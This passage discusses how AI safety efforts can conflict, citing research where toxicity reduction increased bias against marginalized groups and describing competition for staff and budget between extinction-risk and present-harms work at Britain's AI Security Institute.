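Even technical safeguards can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalized groups. Swoboda and colleagues give the milder example of a developer that spends its effort on removing biased material from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

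The clearest conflict is over staff, as at Britain's AI Security Institute. An engineer who tests language models could work on either extinction risk or present harms, and a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose. More money would ease the problem, and some specialists don't compete, since a virologist wouldn't otherwise be auditing hiring software. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside cases where the two kinds of work compete for resources, so their survey can't show how common those cases are.
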